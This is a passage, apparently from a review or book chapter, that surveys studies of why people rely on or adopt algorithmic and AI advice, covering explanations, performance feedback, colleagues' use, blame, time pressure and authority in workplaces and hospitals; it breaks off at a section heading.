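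Some participants also saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the model, either overall or for that couple. Some learned after each couple whether the pair had gone on a second date. Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned participants to the six possible combinations and paid them according to their performance.

Learning the outcomes raised weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by roughly 0.1 to 0.15, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant. Pooling the two experiments made the effect of the charts clearer, but it still depended on how the researchers treated cases where the person and the model had nearly agreed at the start. The charts may have helped a little, perhaps a third to a half as much as the outcomes did.

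Ahn and colleagues relied on people's reports of how easy the charts were to understand. Their result therefore applies only to two popular kinds of chart, and a chart that taught people more might have done better. Seeing outcomes presumably raised reliance because this model was more accurate than people were on average. Seeing a model fail repeatedly should lower reliance.

Even a bare claim about a model's performance can affect how much people use it. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021), 449 online workers ran a lemonade stand in a game for small sums of real money. From the third day, an adviser recommended how many cups to make. Only the wording around the advice differed between groups. Some people read that an algorithm had based it on several years of data from lemonade stands. Others read that the algorithm had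 also used their own sales and market demand, or that it made the recommendation "with 90 percent certainty". Two more groups got only the recommended number, one from an algorithm and the other from a human expert.

On the first day of advice, 73 percent of the people who read about the algorithm's 90 percent certainty followed its advice, compared with an average of 57 percent for the other versions. The advantage over giving no reasons was only marginally significant (p < 0.10) after Ben David and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and people's opinions of the adviser. They call the measure adoption, but it is closer to reliance because it covers a single day's decision.

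The players could then judge the adviser by its results. It was perfect for several days, and the share of all participants who took its advice rose from 60 to 85.5 percent. Then it recommended ten cups on a day with no demand. By the next day, the share taking the algorithm's advice had fallen by 41 percent among people who had read no reasons, but by only 21 percent among those who had read about the 90 percent certainty. People who expect the adviser to be wrong one time in ten may be less put off by a single failure. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the share fell by only 16 percent among people who had read about sales and demand.

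Players who read any of the reasons were also willing to pay more to keep the algorithm's advice, about 1.8 coins compared with 1.0 (a coin was worth two cents). Understanding can hardly explain these differences, because none of the reasons would help a player work out why the algorithm recommended six cups and not seven. The questionnaires covered trust and how good the explanation seemed.

A performance record does not always change what people do. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues gave online workers a job much like the stock planner's, deciding each day how many loaves to order for a bread shop. In each of 30 rounds, the workers made their own estimate, saw an algorithm's recommendation and chose between the two. Always following the algorithm would have increased their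 profit by about 10 percent on average.

| What people saw besides the recommendation | Rounds in which they followed it | Trust afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| General information about AI | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| The reasoning behind the algorithm's design | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| The algorithm's steps, as a decision tree | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both the reasoning and the steps | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Their own total profit beside the algorithm's | 48.2% | 4.84 |

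People who could compare their profits with the algorithm's trusted it significantly more than people who got only general information, but did not follow it significantly more (p = 0.44). This comparison is less reliable than the others because Altintas and colleagues recruited the profit group four months after the rest. People who saw both the reasoning and the steps followed the algorithm least. Altintas and colleagues think these people believed they could beat the algorithm because they could reproduce its calculation, much as in the experiments on simple averages.

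People also relied on the algorithm more but trusted it less when demand was harder to predict. They followed it in 48.3 percent of rounds when demand varied widely and in 37.5 percent when it was steady, but their trust was a full point lower when demand varied widely. They may have trusted their own judgment even less than they trusted the algorithm.

The running totals may have added little because these participants already learned each day how many loaves they could have sold. In the speed-dating experiments, people without feedback never learned how any prediction turned out. Evidence of performance probably has the most effect on people who otherwise have none. It is also harder to interpret in a business like the bread shop, where even the best possible order will look wrong on many days.

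### Mixed results among clinicians

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) summarises a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which also found no consistent effect. Explanations sometimes raised clinicians' trust, sometimes made no difference and sometimes lowered it. They tended to raise trust when they were clear, short and relevant to the clinical task. Explanations that were confusing, demanding or unsuited to the task could leave trust unchanged or reduce it. Clear, relevant explanations may raise trust because they are easier to understand, but they also save clinicians time and make the system look competent, and either of those could be the reason. The review also deals with trust rather than use, and the bread-shop experiment shows that trust can change without a change in reliance.

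Kelly and colleagues interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they tried out a model on invented patient records. The model used a patient's questionnaire answers to estimate which of four treatments the patient needed, such as treatment for depression or for panic disorder. It listed the answers that counted for and against each prediction and showed how uncertain it was. The psychologists said these features helped them trust the model, partly because weighing points for and against resembled their own reasoning. But they would rely on it only for low-risk work, such as preparing for a first interview with a patient, and only if it reliably flagged any risk of suicide. They also wanted ongoing data on its performance. None of the psychologists used the model's advice on a real patient in the study. Like the physicians Teach and Shortliffe questioned more than forty years earlier,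 they were describing what they thought would persuade them.

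## How colleagues and managers affect whether people use a model

Most participants in the experiments so far encountered a model on a screen and knew nobody else who used it. Employees usually know who helped build a tool, whether their colleagues use it and what their manager thinks of it. This knowledge seemed to matter when DeStefano, Kellogg, Menietti and Vendraminelli compared a transparent model with a black box at Tapestry, the company behind Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman.

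### The experiment at Tapestry

Tapestry's allocators, like the stock planner in the earlier examples, decide how many of each product to send to each store, and they try to maximise sales. In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Brown describes the two algorithms that advised them. For half of the decisions, the advice came from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the rest, it came from a machine-learning model that looked for patterns in the last 16 weeks of data and accounted for promotions and holidays. An allocator could work through the weighted average by hand, but not the machine-learning model. Both algorithms made recommendations that conflicted with what the allocators had first thought of sending.

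The allocators accepted more of the black box's recommendations and got better results with it. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the average led to more empty shelves, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

That last comparison matters because the black box used more information, which gave the allocators a good reason to prefer it. An allocator who sends extra bags for a holiday is correcting something that a three-week average misses. But if most of the overruling had been of this kind, it should have raised sales, and it lowered them. Allocators may still have accepted the black box partly because they knew it allowed for holidays and promotions. They would then have been acting on something they understood about the model, even though they couldn't follow its calculation.

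To find out what had happened, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees (ten decision makers, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers). They arrived at two explanations.

They call the first overconfident troubleshooting. A person rejects a transparent model's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand a complex process. According to Brown, allocators who got a surprising number often made up a story connecting the model's inputs to its output, then overruled the model because of that story.

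Even a true story can lead someone to overcorrect a model, as the stock planner's three-week average shows. The model recommends fourteen handbags, and the planner sees that last week's sales of 17 bags have a weight of 0.5 in the forecast. She correctly remembers that a tour group bought five of them, decides that the forecast is too high and sends eight. But taking out those five bags lowers the forecast by only 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 bags, from 14.1 to 11.6, so the correction justifies sending twelve. The black box would not have shown her how last week's sales affected the forecast, so she would have had nothing to base such a story on.

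The second explanation is social proof, which means taking other people's behaviour or endorsement as evidence of what to do when one is unsure. The allocators couldn't check the black box's reasoning themselves, but they knew that respected peers with the same job and experience had helped to develop and test it. This is fairly good evidence, since an experienced allocator would probably notice if a model kept sending handbags to the wrong stores. DeStefano and colleagues limit the claim to situations that people see as highly uncertain, where a colleague's opinion is most useful to an allocator.

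### Two causes that arrived together

The allocators compared a transparent average with a black box that their peers had worked on. Because transparency and peer involvement varied together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the difference in acceptance. The table gives invented acceptance rates for three possible situations.

| | Transparent, no peers | Transparent, peers | Black box, no peers | Black box, peers |
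|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only transparency matters | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Only peer involvement matters | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| People accept more only when both apply | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |

The first and last columns correspond to the two models at Tapestry, and each has the same entry in all three rows. A company would need to know the middle columns to decide what to do. If only peer involvement matters, the company can keep its transparent model and ask respected allocators to help test it, but if only transparency matters, their help won't affect acceptance.

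DeStefano and colleagues favour something like the bottom row. Brown quotes them as saying that the combination of peer involvement and a model that people could not question made allocators more likely to accept its recommendations. Such an interaction is the hardest of the three to establish without the missing columns. The evidence comes from interviews in which people explained their decisions afterwards, and only ten of the interviewees made such decisions.

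Other experiments give a little support to the first explanation. The forecasters studied by Haubitz and colleagues had no co-workers to consider, and they still relied less on a model once they knew it was a simple average. Transparency can therefore lower reliance without social proof. It is less clear whether overconfidence is the reason, because the allocators may also have thought a three-week average was too simple for the job.

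There is no comparable evidence from Tapestry itself for the second explanation. It would be a mistake to conclude from the experiment that companies should hide how their models work, and premature to conclude that a few well-chosen testers will win over everyone else.

### A coding tool at Microsoft

Social influence on adoption is easier to see in a company where thousands of people could start using the same tool at any time. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied such a case at Microsoft in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, using records of what engineers did rather than what they said. The engineers could use GitHub's Copilot CLI, where they type a request as a text command and an agent built on a language model carries out the steps, partly on its own. The records cover adoption but not how closely anyone followed the tool's suggestions.

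Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied the period from 5 January to 29 April 2026. They excluded engineers who had already used Copilot CLI, as well as those with access to Claude Code, a rival tool from Anthropic, because someone with another tool available faces a different choice. They defined first use as opening Copilot CLI for the first time, and retention as using it on at least five of the fourteen days starting with the first use, or roughly half of the working days in a fortnight. This standard is easier to meet than still using a tool after six months, and someone could meet it while the tool was still a novelty.

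For each engineer and each week, they worked out how many colleagues had used the tool in the previous fourteen days. They counted three kinds of colleague:

- skip-level peers, who report up to the same manager's manager;
- review partners, with whom the engineer had exchanged at least three code reviews in the months before the rollout;
- the engineer's direct manager.

They then estimated the chance that an engineer who had not yet tried the tool would do so in a given week. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up the contributions of several factors to the logarithm of the odds:

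log odds of first use = week + division + engineer's own characteristics + colleagues' recent use

The week term accounts for anything that affected everyone, such as a holiday or a company-wide announcement, and the division term accounts for differences between large parts of the company. The engineer's characteristics were career stage, years at Microsoft, how much code they had been producing and how often they had used the older version of Copilot, which works inside a code editor. Once an engineer had tried the tool, they dropped out of this calculation and entered a similar one for retention.

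The table shows some of the results. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code. Colleagues usually review the change before it is added.

| Compared with an engineer for whom the figure was zero | Odds of first use | Odds of retention |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of skip-level peers had used the tool | +216% | +66% |
| A quarter or more of review partners had used it | +54% | similar rise |
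| Direct manager had used it | +82% | +22% |
| 60 or more days of earlier Copilot use in an editor | +83% | between −12% and −15% |
| Two or more pull requests a week before the rollout | +34% | +31% |

An increase of 216 percent multiplies the odds by 3.16, which is not the same as multiplying the chance by 3.16. If an engineer with no skip-level peers on the tool had a 2 percent chance of trying it in a given week, the odds would be 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. Multiplying by 3.16 gives odds of 0.0645, which is a chance of about 6.1 percent. If these weekly chances stayed the same for sixteen weeks, about 28 percent of engineers with the 2 percent chance would have tried the tool, compared with 63 percent of those with the 6.1 percent chance.

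The table doesn't show that peers matter more than managers. The figure for skip-level peers compares a group where many people used the tool with one where nobody did, while the figure for the manager depends on one person.

Colleagues' use of the tool was more strongly associated with whether engineers tried it than with whether they kept using it, except among review partners, where the two associations were about equally strong. Continued use seems to have depended more on the engineers' work. Those who had been producing the most code were more likely both to try the tool and to keep using it. Engineers who used Copilot CLI or Claude Code early on merged about 24 percent more pull requests than Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate they would have otherwise. People may have kept using the tool because they found it useful, but this evidence is limited because the early users had chosen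 to start and a merged pull request is not always valuable.

Engineers who had used the older Copilot a lot were more likely to open the new tool but less likely to keep using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that they may have stopped because they had a familiar tool to go back to. Using a tool a lot doesn't necessarily mean understanding it, and nobody tested what these engineers knew. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that people drop AI tools because they aren't used to them.

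The engineers' own job level and time at the company mattered much less. Junior engineers had 13 to 14 percent lower odds of trying the tool than mid-level engineers, and engineers one step above mid-level had about 22 percent higher odds. Managers did not differ detectably. Time at the company hardly mattered, though people in their first year had 11 percent higher odds of first use.

### Shared work, shared instructions and teaching

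Engineers whose colleagues used Copilot CLI might have tried it anyway. Murphy-Hill and colleagues say they can't separate the influence of peers from homophily, the tendency of similar people to cluster together. Comparing engineers within the same division only partly solves this problem, because a large division contains many kinds of team. A team that manages servers by typing commands would find a command-line tool useful, and its members probably share a manager's manager. They could all start using Copilot CLI in the same month without mentioning it to one another.

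An employee and their skip-level peers could also have received the same instruction. If a senior manager tells the whole group to try the tool, many people will first use it around the same time, and this will appear in the regression as an effect of skip-level peers. That would be a social effect, but not social proof. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that a manager's own use may come with an explicit or implicit directive.

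The results hint slightly that engineers did not start using the tool mainly because they had watched someone else benefit from it. If they had, review partners would probably matter most, since they regularly see each other's work. But the link with first use was much stronger for skip-level peers, many of whom an engineer may rarely work with. The evidence is weak, partly because the same person can be both a review partner and a skip-level peer, which makes it harder to separate the two effects in the regression. An engineer may also have only a handful of review partners, so the share who use the tool is a rougher measure.

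The timing is evidence that colleagues influenced the engineer. They used the tool before the engineer had opened it, so the engineer's use can't have prompted theirs. But a common cause could also explain the pattern if it reached some people a week or two before others.

If colleagues did influence whether people used a model, they could have done so by teaching, and good teaching would raise understanding. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point to earlier research in which programmers learned about new tools very effectively from their peers. A colleague can show someone which commands to type, which makes the tool easier to use without explaining much about the model. A colleague can also explain that the model writes decent tests but handles old database code badly. Someone who has learned this can predict some of the model's errors, which is one of the more demanding tests of understanding.

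Colleagues may help people understand a model better than an on-screen explanation does, because they know what the person is working on and can answer questions. A strong link between colleagues' use and a person's first use is therefore consistent with the idea that understanding raises adoption. The Microsoft records can't settle this because they don't measure what anyone understood.

Colleagues may also make a tool more useful by leaving examples and instructions for engineers who join their team later. Two weeks after an internal day of AI demonstrations and tutorials, 609 attendees answered a survey about how their work had changed. Some said they had used the tools to update documentation and build things for their teams. But attendees were probably keener on AI than most people, and their answers don't explain why someone who stayed away never opened the tool.

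To separate these routes, researchers would need to introduce the tool to some randomly chosen teams before others and test what people understand along the way. It would also help to run the experiment outside Microsoft, which sells AI tools, owns the company that makes Copilot CLI and encourages its staff to use such products. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, note that all this may have influenced their study. Employees may interpret their colleagues' behaviour differently in a company whose managers are indifferent to AI or suspicious of it.

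### Experiments that change what people hear about others

Experimenters can avoid the problem of similar colleagues by controlling what participants learn about other people. This information can convey what psychologists call a descriptive norm, which is what others do, or an injunctive norm, which is what others approve of. The stock planner learns a descriptive norm when she sees that most planners follow the model, and an injunctive norm when her manager says that they should. UTAUT's social influence is closer to an injunctive norm, while social proof works mainly through descriptive norms.

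In *Why trust an algorithm?*, Alexander, Blinder and Zak (2018) compared a descriptive norm with information about accuracy. According to Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, observing that others used an algorithm increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. In the speed-dating experiments, seeing how predictions turned out increased reliance more than charts of the model's reasoning did. If other people's use is more persuasive still, the content of an explanation may matter less than being told that others use the model. But popularity is weaker evidence than a performance record, unless the other users have had a chance to check the results.

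Kornowicz and colleagues asked whether it matters who sets the norm. They had 245 people in the UK imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who had to write a market analysis and was unsure how. The employee could use an AI tool such as ChatGPT or ask a senior analyst. Depending on the version, the employee noticed that either the boss or some colleagues usually used the tool, or that they usually asked the analyst. The story then stated which option the employee had chosen, and it always ended with a client complaining that the report lacked critical insights. Participants rated how much they regretted the decision in the employee's place.

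The table shows average regret on a five-point scale, combining the versions with the boss and those with colleagues.

| What others at the firm usually did | Employee used the AI tool | Employee asked the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a senior analyst | 4.32 | 3.19 |
| Used an AI tool | 3.90 | 3.25 |

People regretted using AI more than asking the analyst, whatever others did. The gap in regret was 1.13 points when others usually asked an analyst and 0.65 points when they used AI, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.009).

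Almost all of this change came from people who imagined using the AI tool. Those who imagined asking the analyst felt about the same regret even when everyone else used AI. In this story, at least, colleagues' use of AI made having used it less embarrassing, but put no noticeable pressure on someone who preferred to ask a person.

Whether the boss or the colleagues set the norm made no significant difference (p = 0.106). Kornowicz and colleagues had expected the boss to matter more, and suggest that the story may not have made the boss's higher status clear enough. The story also gave no sign of what the boss approved of, and approval is presumably a large part of a real manager's influence. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a company should start with its managers or with its keenest junior staff.

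Bogard and Shu (2022) found a larger effect of norms in an earlier series of experiments. Kornowicz and colleagues report that in those experiments, going against the norm affected regret more than using an algorithm did, and people preferred the algorithm once it was the normal choice. In the consulting story, using AI had more than three times the effect of going against the norm, and the norm reduced the reluctance to use AI but didn't reverse it. The experiments measured regret differently, and Bogard and Shu used medical decisions and sports predictions with money at stake, but nobody knows which of these differences matters.

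It is also less certain that regret affects whether people use a model. Kornowicz and colleagues conclude that people imitate others largely to avoid regret, but their participants didn't choose whether to imitate anyone, because the choice was already made in the stories they were given. The conclusion holds only if people foresee the regret before they decide, foresee it about as strongly as they later feel it, and give it more weight than considerations such as saving an afternoon's work. The choice also turned out badly in every story, and someone who expects the AI tool to do well may give little thought to how they would feel if it failed.

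When participants explained how they would justify their choice to a manager, many blamed it on having overestimated the analyst or the AI. People may follow the norm partly to have an excuse ready, a motive that has more to do with responsibility than with evidence about the model.

These studies can show that information about others changes how people feel about using AI, and Alexander and colleagues' result suggests that it also changes what they do. But none of the studies varied how well people understood the AI system, so they leave open whether the effects of social information and explanations add to each other, or whether people who understand a model well stop caring what colleagues do with it. Social proof theory predicts the latter, since people should look to others mainly when they are unsure.

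### Showing what colleagues did with earlier recommendations

A company can display what colleagues do with a model beside each recommendation, instead of leaving people to pick it up themselves. The idea comes from researchers who thought that explanation tools focused too much on the algorithm. In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) still mostly offer an argument for it. They reason that powerful systems nearly always operate among people who have relationships with one another, so designers need to know who is asking for an explanation and in what setting. In the paper's case study, people judged how an AI agent explained its moves in the video game *Frogger*, which involved no colleagues.

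Ehsan and colleagues developed the idea for workplaces in 2021 and called it social transparency. The tool adds notes to each recommendation about who did what with earlier ones, when and why. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) illustrates it with Aziz, a salesman who has to offer a client a price. An AI tool suggests one and lists the main factors behind it, such as his sales quota, the prices other clients pay and the product's cost. Aziz accepts the suggestion, but the client finds the price too high and walks out.

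With social transparency, Aziz would have seen that more than 65 percent of his colleagues had rejected the tool's recommended price. This is a descriptive norm, meaning information about what other people do. He would also have seen a note that a director, Jess, had sold the product at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic. He could check that reason against his own case by asking whether this client's budget had been cut too.

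How much a planner can learn from a colleague's decision depends heavily on the reason for it and its date. Suppose the stock planner sees that a colleague sent six handbags to the same shop when the model recommended fourteen. On its own, this looks like evidence against the model. If the colleague noted that the shop was closed for repairs that week in May, and it is now September, the planner can ignore the decision. If the colleague noted that the shop always runs short of storage space, the planner has learned information the model lacks.

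Notes of this kind can therefore improve people's understanding of even a black-box model by helping them recognise cases in which its output will be wrong, though the notes don't help them calculate that output. Ehsan and Riedl stress that the notes work with any model because they require no access to its insides. This is an advantage with a large language model, whose billions of parameters would mean nothing to most users.

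The 2021 study involved people who used AI systems in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare. Ehsan and Riedl report that social transparency helped these people judge how far to trust the AI and gave them grounds to contest its recommendations. Interviews are a good way to find out what information people are missing, and they can also reveal uses that no designer had considered. Aziz's case is convincing largely because anyone who has worked in sales will recognise it.

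But interviews can't show how much the notes would change Aziz's price, or whether the new price would be better. People considering a scenario pay attention to every note because they have nothing else to do. At work they would also have phones to answer, and someone would first have to write the notes. The nurse-scheduling study found a gap between what people say and what they do, and there is no obvious reason to expect colleagues' notes to be an exception.

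The headline figure can also mislead planners. Suppose the first two planners to get a new recommendation overrule it because of circumstances peculiar to their shops. The third sees that both overruled it and does the same without looking closely, so the fourth sees that all three have overruled it. The figure soon appears to reflect the judgment of a whole department, although only two people formed their own view and neither thought the model was wrong in general. In the same way, planners may accept a bad recommendation because the first few people did. Written reasons would help, but only for those who read past the percentage.

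Social information can also reduce use, which matters to a company that hopes to increase it. If Aziz had seen this information, he would have relied on the model less, and he might have kept the client.

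## Responsibility, time and the authority to act on a recommendation

A person can understand and believe a recommendation and still not act on it. The stock planner may agree that the shop could sell fourteen handbags but send eight because her manager complains about unsold bags, because she has forty more shops to finish before lunch, or because the warehouse has only eight left. A better explanation of the model would not remove any of these obstacles.

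The most detailed studies of such obstacles come from hospitals and child-welfare offices. Those from 2019 to 2022 followed professionals who used a tool on real cases, but the tools were older ones that produced a risk score or another estimate, or marked an image. The 2026 studies of clinicians are more up to date but further from daily work, because they asked people about prototypes.

### Who takes the blame for a wrong decision

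Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months at a large American teaching hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). They watched 40 radiologists in three departments for more than 500 hours, recorded over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. One department used an AI tool to look for lung cancer, another used one to look for breast cancer, and the third used one to estimate children's "bone age", a measure of how far the skeleton has developed. The radiologists made their own diagnosis before opening the tool's result, which came without an explanation and usually differed from theirs. Only the radiologists looking for lung cancer regularly took the results into account.

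One of the lung radiologists asked how anyone could trust the machine that much when "at the end of the day, you're still responsible". Yet she worked in the department that used its tool most. Responsibility seems to have made people there check the tool's results rather than ignore them. They zoomed in on each area the tool had marked, changed the contrast, looked at earlier scans and then accepted or overruled the result.

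Responsibility was more of an obstacle when a tool's result implied doing less. A breast radiologist said that if an area worried her, she couldn't skip a biopsy just because the tool hadn't marked it. In one case, a patient came back for more images because of an area the tool hadn't marked, and a second radiologist judged it harmless. Following the tool might have spared the patient a visit, but the hospital lacked the long-term records to show whether the tool was right.

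Ignoring good advice can be sensible for an employee who is blamed more for some mistakes than for others. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that six extra handbags will sell, earning the company $600, and a 30 percent chance that none will, costing it $300. Sending them earns the company an average of 0.7 × 600 − 0.3 × 300 = $330. But if the planner gets no credit for extra sales and has to account for every unsold bag, sending them gives her only a 30 percent chance of trouble, so she may send eight bags without the extra six even if she believes all these numbers.

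Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina a mock-up of a tool that estimates the risk of a patient's treatment failing. Prescribers raised liability and their authority to decide more often than support staff, who talked more about workflow and coordinating care. This is consistent with blame mattering most to the person who signs the prescription. But the sample included only four physicians and two nurse practitioners, and nobody was using the tool to treat a patient.

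The issue also arises outside medicine. Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026), in *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, held workshops with 15 designers of websites, apps and similar products. Whether and how these designers adopted AI tools depended partly on how their teams divided responsibility and on their employers' compliance rules.

Fear of blame can also push people towards a recommendation. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a call. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the county's guidelines strongly encourage an investigation when the score is among the highest. A worker who decides not to investigate such a call and turns out to be wrong will presumably find the decision hard to defend, whatever they thought of the score.

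### Time to weigh a recommendation

On a typical day, each breast radiologist in the study by Lebovitz and colleagues evaluated more than 100 patients, spending less than three minutes on each. Another half-minute per patient would have added at least 50 minutes to the day. The radiologists usually glanced at the areas the tool had marked and dismissed them, and one said of the results, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it".

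| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | High, with pressure to work quickly | Over 100 patients a day | Seven or eight cases a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
| Uncertainty before seeing the tool's result | High | High | Lower |
| Ways to check the result | Detailed CT scans with many settings, earlier scans | Mammograms, earlier images, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray and a textbook |
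| Took the tool's results into account | Regularly | Rarely | Rarely |

Time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because all three departments were under it and the lung radiologists still spent extra time on their tool's results. They seem to have got more from that time, because they thought the tool found nodules they would have missed, and a CT scan gave them plenty of ways to check its findings. A bone-age radiologist who disagreed with the tool could only look again at the same X-ray and the same textbook.

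Lebovitz and colleagues also point out that radiologists normally ask for a colleague's opinion only when they are particularly unsure. The tools produced a result for every case, so radiologists had to deal with disagreements between the tools' results and their own judgment even in cases they had found easy.

Explanations also take time to read. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at a US community hospital that used a machine-learning system called TREWS to warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Clinicians could look up how much each input contributed to a warning, but other demands on their time limited how much they explored such features.

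An organisation can sometimes give the job of weighing recommendations to someone with more time. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how Duke University's hospital did this with Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model they had developed. An earlier warning system had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86 percent of its notifications. With Sepsis Watch, a specialist nurse monitors the warnings on an iPad and phones the physician about high-risk patients.

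The evidence on Sepsis Watch comes from 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation by an anthropologist with independent funding. The paper's other contributors had built or run the tool, so they had reason to see the arrangement as a success. They also changed the model, the alerts and the staffing together, so the study can't show how much the nurses' role contributed.

### Fit with professional judgment and working habits

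An accurate recommendation can come in a form that people can't easily use. The bone-age tool gave results such as "11 years 8 months", while the radiologists matched each X-ray to a textbook with one picture per year of age. One said she would have no answer if somebody asked how she knew it was 11 years and 8 months.

The developers of TREWS, by contrast, adapted it to the way clinicians already worked. Physicians wanted to confirm a warning by examining the patient, so the system waited for a sign of organ trouble before sending one. The warning therefore came later than it might have, but clinicians could check it at the bedside.

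None of the 20 clinicians fully understood the machine learning behind TREWS. Some wrongly thought it just checked whether measurements had passed fixed limits, as the previous system did. The clinicians generally responded to its warnings anyway, and did not think knowing the logic behind a particular warning would change their decision.

In later data from five hospitals over two years, clinicians entered an assessment for 89 percent of the system's 31,591 alerts. Henry and colleagues say that users of most such systems respond to between 6 and 45 percent. But clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38 percent of the alerts they assessed, so they had adopted the system without agreeing with most of its warnings.

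This is good evidence that people can make a model part of their work without knowing how it calculates its results, but it doesn't show that comprehension is irrelevant. The clinicians said they had learned how TREWS behaved by watching it with different kinds of patient. That experience may have enabled them to predict its warnings quite well, though nobody tested this.

Whether a model fits professional judgment also depends on what it leaves out. The HIV clinicians looked first for two familiar measurements, the amount of virus in the blood and the count of the immune cells it attacks. They also wanted the tool to consider whether a patient had stable housing, insurance and a supportive family, but the model's data did not include income or living conditions. A clinician who knows this has a good reason to overrule the model for a patient who has just become homeless.

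Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. They considered a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient is likely to deteriorate. Twelve of the 14 linked trust to whether the tool agreed with their own thinking. If clinicians trust a tool only when it agrees with them, it can reassure them but will rarely change their decisions.

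When an organisation introduces a tool without explaining it properly, staff may try to work it out for themselves. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) studied child-welfare screeners through contextual inquiry, watching them work and asking them about it as they went. According to a summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the screeners had learned little about the tool from their agency, found it unreliable and made a game of working out how it behaved. They evidently wanted to understand it, but the study did not compare them with screeners who had received a good explanation, so it can't show that one would have made them follow the tool's score more.

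It is also unclear whether following the score more often would have improved decisions. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022), researchers revisited their own comparison of Allegheny's tool with the decisions of staff who could see its score. In their first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percent more accurate, but in the new one it was 2 percent less accurate. They no longer draw a clear conclusion, so a worker who overrules the score is not necessarily making a mistake.

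### The authority and means to act

The person who sees a recommendation may not have the authority to act on it. The nurses who monitor Sepsis Watch are not allowed to diagnose or treat sepsis themselves. The emergency physicians can do both, but they learn of warnings only by phone and do not see the tool's screen. A nurse would therefore see an explanation on the screen, but the physician who makes the decision would not.

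The nurses dealt with this by opening the patient's full record before phoning, a step nobody had designed, so that they could describe the case and answer the physician's questions. They had good reason to prepare, because only 20 percent of the patients above the high-risk threshold turned out to have sepsis.

In child protection, the authority to decide can belong to a team. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a tool similar to Allegheny's, describes meetings in which social workers first heard a full account of the allegation. One person, usually the supervisor, then looked up the risk score. Managers encouraged teams to consult the score but did not require it. The team talked until everyone agreed, so a social worker who understood the score perfectly would still have had to persuade the others.

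A prediction can strengthen the position of someone with less authority. One junior doctor in the Australian study expected such tools to become "bargaining chips" within clinical teams, because colleagues trust data more than someone's gut feeling. If so, a nurse who had already reached the same conclusion as the model might still use its warning to get a senior doctor to the bedside.

People with the authority to act also need something useful to do. An HIV clinician who could already judge a patient's risk from blood tests told Wu and colleagues, "I need something to intervene on." The clinician imagined a patient with a 67 percent risk of treatment failure, with homelessness accounting for 15 points. A social worker could then try to find the patient housing. Explanations appealed to this clinician because they might suggest what to do next, which is different from making the prediction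 more believable.

However, these explanations can easily mislead people about what will help a patient. The prototype used LIME, which estimates how changes to the inputs would affect the model's output, not the patient's health. If homeless patients in the data also tended to lack insurance, the model might attribute some of the risk from lacking insurance to homelessness, and housing alone would not remove that risk.

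The same problem affects counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the model to give another result. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed three kinds of explanation to 15 German professionals who treat heart disease. The professionals valued counterfactuals for suggesting what to do, but Haas and colleagues warn that using them to choose a treatment requires care.

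Sometimes everyone accepts a decision but has difficulty carrying it out. Clinicians at Duke thought most failures in treating sepsis came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses. The national treatment standard involves dozens of steps within six hours, so Sendak and colleagues built most of Sepsis Watch's functions around monitoring patients and tracking those steps.

Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, treats making sense of AI output as a task for an organisation, not just for one person. In the chapter's examples from predictive maintenance, where AI forecasts when machines will need repair, specialists interpret the output together, change how they work and refine the rules for improving the system. On this account, a company that wants people to act on explanations has to decide who discusses them and who may change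 the work as a result. The chapter sets out ten possible arrangements but does not test whether any of them makes people use AI more.

### Explaining a decision to someone else

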